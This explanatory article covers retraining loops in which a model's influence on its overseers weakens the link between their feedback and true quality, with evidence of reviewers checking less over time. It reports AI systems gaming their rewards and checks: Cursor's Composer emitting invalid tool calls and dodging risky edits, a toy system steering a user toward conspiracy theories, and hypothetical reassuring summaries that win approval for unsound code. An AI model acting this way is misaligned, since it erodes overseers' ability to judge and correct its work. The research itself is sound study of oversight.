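# Stable retraining points where overseer feedback no longer tracks true quality

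## What is a stable retraining point?

A stable retraining point is a machine-learning model that stays the same when its developer deploys it, collects data on how it performs in use, and retrains it on those data. Companies now retrain many AI models this way, and much of the data consists of people's judgments of the model's own work, such as a reviewer's approval of a code change, a paid rater's choice between two answers, or a user's decision to accept or delete a suggestion. The people who make these judgments are the model's overseers, and their recorded judgments are its feedback. Developers collect feedback to measure true quality, meaning how good the work is by the standard they care about, whether or not anyone has noticed. But a model can also influence its overseers, so retraining may settle at an uninformative stable point, where the feedback carries little or no information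 about true quality. The mathematics of stable points is well established, but it is much less certain whether real overseers and models end up at an uninformative one.

### Once round the retraining loop

Coding assistants illustrate the loop well because some of them complete it in hours. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on programmers' reactions to its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that the company releases a version of the model, records which suggestions people accept or reject, adjusts the model, and releases it again. Releasing a version and gathering its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified form of the scoring rule, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance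 is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate.

The chance p depends on the programmer as well as the suggestion. Suppose a careful programmer accepts one kind of suggestion 20% of the time. Showing it then scores −0.05 on average, so training pushes the model away from it. Some months later, the same programmer is used to pressing the key and accepts 30%. Showing it now scores +0.05 on average, so training pushes the model towards it, although the suggestions are no better. These figures are invented, but the scoring rule is real, and it can't distinguish better suggestions from a more relaxed programmer.

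Cursor runs a similar loop for Composer, a larger model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours in which engineers turn users' responses into reward signals, update the model, run it against a fixed set of tests, and deploy it if it has not got worse. The tests matter because users' habits cannot shift the scores on them.

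Other developers repeat the retraining cycle more slowly, with paid raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and then optimises the main model to score well with the reward model. Raters then compare the new answers, and the cycle repeats. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds and found that the reward model matched the judge it was imitating more closely each time, though the gains shrank in the later rounds. This is encouraging, but their judge was a larger reward model that stayed fixed throughout, so unlike human raters, it could not grow careless or start to favour the model's way of doing things.

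### Performative prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, since any forecast with authority would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecaster could in principle publish a forecast that would still come true, so long as outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when it influences its own target. In their example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

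Their theory needs little notation. Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for one item of data, such as a code change together with the reviewer's verdict on it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on item z. The risk of a model, Risk(θ, D), is its average loss when the items come from a distribution D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, a function that assigns to every model θ the distribution D(θ) which arises once that model is in use. Retraining is then the rule

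θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)),

where t counts the rounds. In words, the next model is the one that does best on the data the current model has brought about. The name for this rule is repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if the rule returns it unchanged:

θₛ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)).

At a stable point, θₛ is both the model that produced the data and the best model for that data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the model changes.

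A developer might instead want the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). The performative optimum is generally a different model from the stable point.

A small example from the same paper shows why. A model has to predict tosses of two kinds of coin. Without the model's influence, one kind lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ and the other with probability 0.5 − μ. The model predicts 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ, and each prediction shifts the coin's actual probability of heads by εθ in the predicted direction. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. There the model predicts a 75% chance of heads for the first kind of coin, and 75% of its tosses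 do land heads.

The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. At that setting the model predicts 83% heads, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The model's average squared error is still lower than at the stable point (0.183 against 0.188), because the stronger prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining from the optimum would give 0.267 in the next round, and later rounds would move back toward the stable point at 0.25.

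### Why stable points resemble echo chambers

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models to echo chambers, where people hear their own opinions repeated and take the repetition for confirmation. At a stable point, a developer can collect as much fresh data as it likes and still find no better model, because the deployed model already fits those data best. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), likewise notes that the data the developer sees there never refute the model. The data that might refute it are those another model would have produced, which the developer does not see. For example, a bank does not see how its applicants would have repaid at a lower interest rate.

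This makes stability easier to check than optimality. A developer can confirm that a model is stable using only that model and the data it brings about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to confirm it is optimal, the developer would have to compare it with every other possible model, each on the data that model would bring about. So a team can tell that retraining has stopped changing its model without knowing whether the model is good.

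How closed a feedback loop is depends on how much of the feedback comes from outside the model. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) writes the average outcome for an item as αf + βh, where f is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, h is the deployed model's prediction, and α and β are their weights. In his example, the outcome is the time people spend watching a video. The video's quality might supply f, while h enters because the platform shows videos with high predicted watch time more prominently. If the developer retrains by minimising plain squared error, the next model is exactly αf + βh. If α is 0 and β is 1, people simply return the model's own scores, so retraining reproduces the deployed model and every model is a stable point, however bad.

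The independent signal is therefore useful, but it may differ from true quality. If raters have always preferred long answers, whichever model they were rating, that preference is also part of f.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use "echo chamber" in the more familiar sense, for people's beliefs. Developers train language models on users' preferences as though these came from an independent source, while users treat the model as an outside opinion, so each side counts its own views twice. The echo chamber that Miller and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. The bank's applicants may have no beliefs about the model, and the data will still fit it.

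### Loss, performative risk and true quality

The loss on current feedback, performative risk and true quality are easy to confuse. The loss on current feedback, Risk(θ, D(θₜ)), measures how badly a candidate model does, judged by the verdicts the present model has brought about. A developer can estimate it from logs. Performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), measures how badly a model does, judged by the verdicts it will itself bring about, and in general a developer can learn it only by deploying the model. Neither formula includes true quality, because z records whether the reviewer approved the code, not whether the code works.

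The gap between feedback and true quality can open without any change in the overseers. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. A broken call on a hard task could never earn a penalty, so Composer learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written, and its rate of editing fell. Jackson and colleagues report that they corrected the scoring both times. They also argue that climbing the reward must give a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Their argument depends on that condition, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

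In a starker case from medicine, the score improves *because* the outcome gets worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better forecast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones more sharply than before. Anyone who monitored only predictive performance would call the deployment a success. The example is built on realistic medical assumptions, and the paper proves that a class of models behaves this way.

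One might hope that the performative optimum escapes this, since it takes a model's effects into account. It does take them into account, but it counts them as gains whenever they lower the loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ, given a current model φ, into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the bracket falls when the model does better under present conditions, which is learning. The bracketed part falls when deploying the model makes conditions easier, which is called steering. The lopsided coin was a harmless example of steering. With human overseers, easier conditions can mean people who are easier to please.

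In this example with invented numbers, the loss is the share of an assistant's code changes that reviewers reject. Assistant A writes sound code 80% of the time, and its reviewers approve 90% of the sound changes and 20% of the unsound ones, or 76% overall. Assistant B writes sound code only 60% of the time but adds a fluent, reassuring summary to each change. Its reviewers approve 95% of the sound changes and 90% of the unsound ones, or 93% overall. B therefore has a much lower performative risk than A, 7% versus 24%. But the approval gap, which is the approval rate of sound work minus that of unsound work, falls from 70 points for A to 5 for B.

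*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system trained for long-run satisfaction has a direct incentive to change the judgement of the people rating it. In the paper's toy example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates the exposure at −100, but once it has made him a believer, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward is to keep showing him the theories. Plain retraining doesn't plan ahead in this way, because each round uses the overseers' current judgement, but it also doesn't correct for overseers who have changed. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the formal structure alone doesn't determine whether the earlier or the later Bob's judgement should count, since the same numbers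 could describe a case where the influence seems welcome.

### Overseers who remember

The basic theory, from Perdomo and colleagues, assumes that a model brings about the same data whenever it is deployed, regardless of which models came before. This assumption fits people badly, since a reviewer who has approved an assistant's work for a year may judge it differently from one who first saw it yesterday. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension, due to Brown and others, in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. A stable point is then a pair consisting of a model and a state of the data. The state no longer shifts while the model stays deployed, and the model is the best fit to that state. For an assistant, the state would have to include its overseers' habits.

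Those habits can spoil the feedback in two ways. As overseers get used to a model that is usually right, their scrutiny (the share of outputs they examine with care) may drop, and they may approve unsound work they would have caught had they looked. Or they may look as carefully as ever but judge by changed standards, having come to think that good work is whatever the model tends to produce. In principle, a developer can expose lax checking by having the same reviewer slowly recheck a sample, but this would not reveal changed standards. To find those, a developer needs some way to estimate the uninfluenced baseline, the judgement the overseers would have given had the model not affected them.

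## Does a stable point have to be a good one?

A stable point does not have to be a good one. Retraining can settle on a model that ranks work in the right order or on the worst model available. The outcome depends on how strongly the model influences the data and how much of the feedback would be the same whichever model was in use.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable point, whatever model it starts from, if ε < γ/L. The letters have these meanings:

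- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters of two models lie a distance d apart, the data they bring about differ by at most εd.
- γ is the curvature of the loss. One can picture the loss as a bowl with the best model at the bottom, and a larger γ means steeper sides.
- L is the smoothness of the loss. If the data change by one unit, the slope of the bowl changes by at most L.

The condition works because it makes each round of retraining bring models closer together. Suppose two models are a distance d apart and each is retrained on the data it has brought about. The two sets of data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two bowls differ by at most Lεd. In a bowl with curvature γ, a change of that size in the slope moves the bottom by at most Lεd/γ. After one round, the models are therefore at most εL/γ times as far apart as before. If that ratio is below 1, repeated retraining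 brings all possible models to the same point.

The ratio also sets how fast the model approaches the stable point. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer. At 0.9 the same progress takes 66 rounds, and at 0.99 almost 700. In the coin example, where ε is 0.2, the distance to the stable point shrinks to a fifth each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions fails. If the loss has slope but no curvature, the model can flip between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Retraining can also fail to settle if the data jump instead of changing gradually. Suppose a model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the number is below a half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists.

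Such jumps are common where people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which step in to help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. A company would create the same kind of jump if it sent a code change to a human reviewer only when a model's confidence in the change was below a cut-off.

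### How far the stable point lies from the best model

When the data barely respond to the model, the stable point is close to the performative optimum, the model with the lowest loss on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Kε/γ, where K is the most the loss itself can change when the data change by one unit. In the coin example with ε = 0.2, the stable point is 0.25 and the optimum is about 0.33. With ε = 0.02, the two points are about 0.204 and 0.208.

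This is reassuring for systems with weak feedback, and it helps explain why researchers often settle for stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a branch of the literature that treats stability as a proxy for optimality, partly because a developer can pursue stability simply by retraining.

But the optimum is best only according to verdicts that the model itself influences. In the earlier example of two code assistants, assistant B had the lower performative risk because its reassuring summaries led reviewers to approve nearly everything. A theorem that places the stable point near B therefore wouldn't show that the model writes working code.

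### Stability under weaker conditions

Human overseers may well respond to a model strongly enough to push εL/γ above 1. A stable point still exists if the loss is convex, the data respond continuously and the parameters have fixed limits, but it can be hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists don't expect an efficient method. The problem is this hard even when εL/γ is just above 1, the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model.

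Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the developer deploy a mixture, which means picking a model at random from a set each time someone uses the system. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from deploying the mixture.

The proof relies on algorithms that have "no regret". Over many rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm comes to match that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. This holds for any sequence of data, including data that depend on the models. The developer runs the algorithm, keeps every model it produced, and mixes them in equal shares. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond. In the problem where retraining flipped between 1 and 0, retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest round gives models that approach one half, which is also the performative optimum.

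The argument also covers people who remember earlier models, which the basic theory does not. In that case, the guarantee is that no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arrived.

This approach can require very many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduced the number to roughly d·log(1/e) for a model with d parameters, where e is the error the developer will tolerate. It also showed that if εL/γ is at most 1, averaging the mixture's parameters gives a single stable model, even at exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. Both results assume a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, and d is in the billions for a large language model. For such models, the work is better read as showing what is possible than as a practical method.

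*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) relaxes the condition in a different way, by assuming that a share s of the data doesn't respond to the model. Retraining then converges if ε < γ/((1 − s)L), so if half of the data is independent of the model, the model's influence on the rest can be twice as strong. If the independent part drifts, the stable point moves, and retraining follows it well only when it moves slowly.

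A stable point need not be a good one. Farina and Perdomo list as an open question which conditions would make stable points optimal. A model can also meet their definition of stability for reasons unrelated to its quality. If overseers approve everything, every model has the same loss, so no model can beat the deployed one and every model is stable.

### How retraining can find the worst model

Miller and colleagues showed that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. This can happen when ε is between γ/(2L) and γ/L, where the convergence theorem still applies. Their example has a single parameter θ, the loss (γ/2)θ² − Lθz, and data z that always equal εθ.

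Let γ = L = 1 and ε = 0.75. If the deployed model is θₜ, the data are z = 0.75θₜ, and the loss θ²/2 − θz is smallest at θ = z. Each retraining therefore multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to the stable point 0. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives the performative risk, 0.5θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ². This is negative everywhere except at 0, so the stable point is the worst model of all.

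The developer would see nothing wrong in the training figures:

| Round | θ | Loss on the data used for training | Loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.750 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.089 | −0.044 |

In every round, the new model has a lower loss than the deployed one on the current data (−0.281 against −0.250 in the first round). Once the developer deploys it, the data change and the loss is higher than before.

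As an illustration, θ could be the length of the explanations an assistant attaches to its work, and z how closely people read them. Longer explanations take more effort to produce (the θ² term), but they help more when people read closely (the θz term). Each retraining treats how closely people currently read as fixed, and at that level slightly shorter explanations score better. People then read less, which makes even shorter explanations score better, until the assistant explains nothing and people read nothing. Retraining gets stuck there because it never tests raising θ and z together, which would benefit the developer.

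If ε were 0.25, the performative risk would be 0.25θ², and 0 would be the best model. Retraining would still converge to it, only faster. As ε passes 0.5, the point changes from best to worst, but retraining converges to it in much the same way on either side. With the original ε, the stable point is worse than the optimum by 0.25 if θ can range from −1 to 1, and by 25 if θ can range from −10 to 10. The gap grows without limit as the range widens.

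The closeness theorem holds here but is useless. With θ between −1 and 1, it guarantees only that the stable point is within 1.5 of the optimum, but every model in that range is within 1 of 0. Zhao (2022) concludes in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* that retraining is not, in general, a reliable way to find the optimum.

Miller and colleagues chose their example to make the failure as stark as possible, but it also occurs in less contrived problems. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study a model that predicts a single number θ under squared loss. The stable point is optimal if deploying the model only shifts the average outcome in proportion to θ, but not if deployment also changes the standard deviation of the outcomes. If the average is μ₀ + μθ and the standard deviation is σ₀ + σθ, the performative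 risk at the stable point is 1 + σ²/(1 − μ)² times the lowest possible risk.

For example, let μ₀ = 1 and μ = σ₀ = σ = 0.5. Retraining settles at θ = 2, where the prediction equals the average outcome and the performative risk is 1.125. The optimum is θ = 0.5, which has half that risk because a lower prediction makes the outcomes vary less. The coin's stable point and optimum differed for the same reason.

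Retraining has not obviously failed here. At the optimum, the model predicts 0.5 while the average outcome is 1.25, because this wrong forecast makes people more predictable. Someone who wants honest forecasts would prefer the stable point. Whether a stable point is good depends on both how close it comes to the optimum and what the loss leaves out.

Kabra and Patel also found that if a developer collects the same number of samples each round, the model hovers around the stable point without quite reaching it. Its average squared distance from that point approaches dσ₀²/(N(1 − μ²)), where N is the number of samples and d is now the number of parameters. With one parameter, σ₀ = 1 and N = 100, this is about 0.013 if μ is 0.5 and 0.053 if μ is 0.9. A strong response from the data therefore also amplifies sampling noise. They suggest collecting more samples as the rounds go on, or adding an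 increasing penalty for moving away from the previous model.

### When part of the feedback is independent

In the worst-point example, all the data come from the model's own influence, since z = εθ. Real feedback usually also includes data that the model doesn't influence. Suppose half of the data stay at z = 1 whatever the model does, and the other half still equal 0.75θ. Retraining then settles at θ = 0.8, where the performative risk is −0.32, compared with 0 for the model at θ = 0. The stable point is no longer the worst one, though it still isn't the optimum.

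Hardt built a general argument on this observation in July 2026. He starts from his formula for the average feedback on an item, αf* + βh (f* is the independent signal and h the deployed model's prediction), and requires α to be above zero. Under squared error this average is also the next model, so at a stable point h = αf* + βh, and therefore

h = αf*/(1 − β).

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the stable point is two-thirds of f*. The model has three and a half times as much weight in the feedback as the signal does, and yet the stable model ranks every item exactly as f* does. In the following example with invented scores, the first model has the order completely backwards:

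| Item | Signal f* | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

By the third round the order is right. The model's influence only carries over its existing scores, at 70% of their size each round, so the initial mistake fades. The signal pushes in the same direction every round, so its effect builds up.

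The order of the scores is more trustworthy than their sizes. If β were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the stable scores would be twice f* instead of two-thirds of it. Much of the feedback also comes from the model's own influence. At the stable point, A's feedback is 53 points higher than C's, but only 16 of those points come from the independent signal, and the other 37 come from the model's influence. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not their absolute scores.

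The result extends beyond squared error. Overseers often give a yes or no, or choose between two answers, and Hardt shows that the same formula then applies to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of approval to the chance of rejection. The result also holds however much the deployed model changes how often each kind of item comes up, because retraining fits the average feedback on each item separately.

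The independent signal can correct mistakes about a kind of item only if the model still shows that kind sometimes. Cursor's Tab, for example, learned to hold back suggestions that programmers were likely to reject. If a system like this never shows a certain kind of suggestion, it gets no feedback that could correct a mistaken choice to withhold it.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's training text is fresh human writing and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance between the model and human writing halves about every seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old generated text in the pool, with the same share of fresh text, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the model has already been through. In both cases the model converges to the distribution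 of the human text itself, not to some multiple of it.

### What regularisation does

If β is 1 or more, the scores grow without limit under plain retraining. With α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, each round multiplies the existing scores by 1.5 and adds 0.2f*. If β is exactly 1, the scores grow by αf* every round and no stable point exists.

Hardt's solution is regularisation, a penalty that developers usually add to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. The developer adds δ times the square of each prediction to the loss, which pulls all predictions towards zero. The next model becomes (αf* + βh)/(1 + δ). For positive β, retraining converges whenever β is below 1 + δ, and it settles at αf*/(1 + δ − β). With β = 1.5 and δ = 1, it settles at 0.4f*. The penalty divides every score by the same number, so it stops the scores from growing without changing their order.

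The resulting model isn't a stable point of the original, unpenalised loss, but it is more useful than that stable point when the model's influence is as strong as β = 1.5. At that value, the formula αf*/(1 − β) gives −0.4f*, so the unpenalised stable point ranks everything backwards. Plain retraining would move away from that point, but a developer who calculated and deployed it would get a model that puts the worst item first and that retraining leaves unchanged.

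Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularisation just to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. This doesn't happen to the ranking in Hardt's model, because the influence is the same for every item, but it may well happen elsewhere.

Smaller scores may not have less influence. If a platform shows videos in order of predicted watch time, halving every prediction changes nothing that viewers see. Hardt covers this case separately by having the developer rescale the model to a fixed size after every round. If the influence is uniform and positive, the ranking still converges to that of f*, however strong the influence is, as long as the first model isn't the exact opposite of f*. In his hypothetical example, a click depends 90% on a platform's display ranking and 10% on the quality of the item. The gap between the model's ranking and the signal's, which Hardt measures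 as an angle, then shrinks by about a tenth each round, so it takes some 22 rounds to remove nine-tenths of it.

For an AI assistant, the closest thing to h is the score that a reward model would give an output. Overseers see outputs from another model that has learned to score well, but never the scores themselves, so their feedback may not follow a formula like αf* + βh.

### Four cases that test the argument

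Hardt assumes that the independent signal has some weight. If it has none, overseers may return the model's own scores (α = 0 and β = 1), which is the earlier case in which every model is stable. With a limited number of samples per round, noise then changes the model and nothing corrects the change, so the model drifts at random.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a developer can always find a predictor whose forecasts match the outcomes on average, however people respond to them, but that such a predictor may explain none of the variation in the outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of approval for every code change, and reviewers follow its predictions, so each change does have that chance. The predicted probabilities are exactly right, but they contain no information about which changes are sound. The model's performative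 risk under squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. A model that predicted 100% for every change would get every change approved and have a performative risk of zero, but it would be equally uninformative.

If α stays at 0 and β is 0.7, overseers follow the model but discount it somewhat. There is now only one stable point, which retraining reaches quickly, and all the scores there are zero. After ten rounds, the differences between items are under 3% of their initial size. In principle the items keep their original order until the scores reach zero, but with limited feedback, noise soon hides it. This stable point meets every criterion in the theory, since it is unique, retraining converges to it from anywhere, and it even minimises performative risk if the noise in the feedback stays constant. But it is completely uninformative, because every item has the same score.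 Starting with a good model does not help, since retraining ends at the same point regardless. A positive α may not last either, because α can fall if overseers check less.

The order can also go wrong when the independent signal is strong. Hardt's main result assumes that the model influences every item equally, but reviewers might trust an assistant more on cryptographic code, which few of them can judge, than on a spelling fix. If β differs between items, each item's stable score is its own signal divided by 1 minus its own β. An item with a signal of 1.0 and no model influence scores 1.0, while an item with a signal of 0.6 and β = 0.5 scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and ranks above it. Hardt states that the stable point need not line up with f* in this case. The items that gain are those on which people rely most on the model, which are probably also the ones where its mistakes are hardest to notice.

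Regularisation can undo this reversal. With a penalty of δ = 1, the scores become 1.0/2 = 0.5 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, which restores the correct order. Any δ above 0.25 is enough in this example, but a developer who doesn't know how β varies can't know how large δ must be. If people respond to the order of the items and not to the size of the scores, the penalty doesn't help. When the developer rescales the model each round, the item with the weaker signal still scores higher, by about 1.13 to 1.

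Finally, f* may measure a lasting bias instead of quality, like the raters' preference for long answers mentioned earlier. Suppose overseers give equal weight to correctness and fluent prose. A plain, correct answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for fluency, so its f* is 0.5. A polished but mostly wrong answer scores 0.4 and 0.9, so its f* is 0.65. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, retraining settles at 0.33 for the correct answer and 0.43 for the wrong one, even if the first model ranked them correctly. Retraining therefore replaces a good model's ranking with a biased one, through the same convergence that lets a good signal correct a bad model. Hardt also shows that, in his model, two successive retrainings are enough to recover αf* from the scores, but the developer still recovers the same blend of correctness and fluency.

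## Do overseers check less as they get used to a model?

Overseers appear to check less as they get used to a model. The evidence is fairly strong over a few hours of work and weaker over months. None of the studies below followed the same overseers through known rounds of retraining. This matters because Hardt's argument gives the independent signal a fixed weight in the feedback, and much of that weight comes from people looking at the work. Most of the recent data concern coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

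### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved. Only the text changed, so approving did no harm.

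Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The approval rate for a planted unsafe command shows much more about how carefully people check than an ordinary approval rate does. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but if almost all the commands are harmless, careful reviewers would approve almost all of them too. Anthropic knew the planted command was unsafe, so every approval of it was a mistake. If the testers approved harmless prompts at the same 97% rate, their approval gap was about 14 points early on and 2 points after 50 prompts. This estimate is rough because the 97% comes from different people doing real work.

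The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they still exercise some judgement. But they may reject a plan simply because they don't want it, and an unwanted plan is easier to notice than a dangerous command in a long series of routine ones. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

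The study varied only how far testers were into a single session, so it cannot show what happens over rounds of retraining. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Working on code that wasn't their own probably made testers less careful, but knowing that someone was evaluating them probably made them more careful.

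Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place, and it blocked 89% of the same planted commands. But other work points in the same direction. *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

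### Months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers for much longer. It covers seven months of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to public GitHub projects in 2025. The sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, reviewers went from approving 27.9% of requests to approving 42.4%. They also asked for changes half as often (down from 11.2% to 5.6%), and their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

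Reviewers became more lenient toward the agents' requests relative to human-written ones. In January, people working on these projects approved 38% of human-written requests and 31% of the agents' requests. By June, their approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for the agents' requests. Individual reviewers differed, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% less so.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got into the habit of approving. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers mostly comment on problems, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. Developers updated the agents during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. The updates make the setting more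 like a real retraining loop than a single session is, but they also make the result harder to interpret.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong.

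People's own accounts are mixed. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. But 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, though they may have overstated how closely they checked.

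### A visible failure brings scrutiny back

Overseers who step in only when something looks wrong will miss mistakes that look right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI and then running an experiment with 36 programmers.

The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and once the AI had done well for a while. Some did this on purpose. One decided they could leave the work to the system after seeing it do a good job. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One said an AI's citation of an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

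In the experiment, each participant completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking overseers whether they are sure therefore reveals little about whether they checked properly.

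Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the example, even repeatedly, may not expose it. A log that records only whether a reviewer ran a test would therefore overstate how carefully reviewers checked the code.

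When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful and that a single success can undo the effect. But the group with the correct task in between had only six people, and across all task orders, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

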